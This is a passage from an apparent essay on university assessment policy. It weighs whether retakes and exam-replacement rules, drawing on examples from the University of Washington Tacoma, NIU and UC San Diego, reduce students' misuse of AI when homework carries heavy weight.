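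Jenny Quinn, who teaches mathematics at the University of Washington's Tacoma campus, gave frequent, low-stakes tests in precalculus in 2020, according to the university's *How to assess learning remotely*. NIU recommends letting students retake quizzes and exams, partly because it thinks the pressure of a single attempt drives them to misuse AI. It doesn't report results, and each retake requires new questions and more marking. Every additional test also requires its own arrangements for disabled students, so extra tests can help anxious students but make things harder for others.

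One course at UC San Diego offers a second chance that takes less work to run, by letting a good final exam replace a poor midterm. But homework counts for half of the grade in that course. If it is graded for correctness, the student from the earlier example gains from copying unless copying lowers their exam score by more than 23 points. Second chances make exams more forgiving, but they do little about AI while homework counts for that much.
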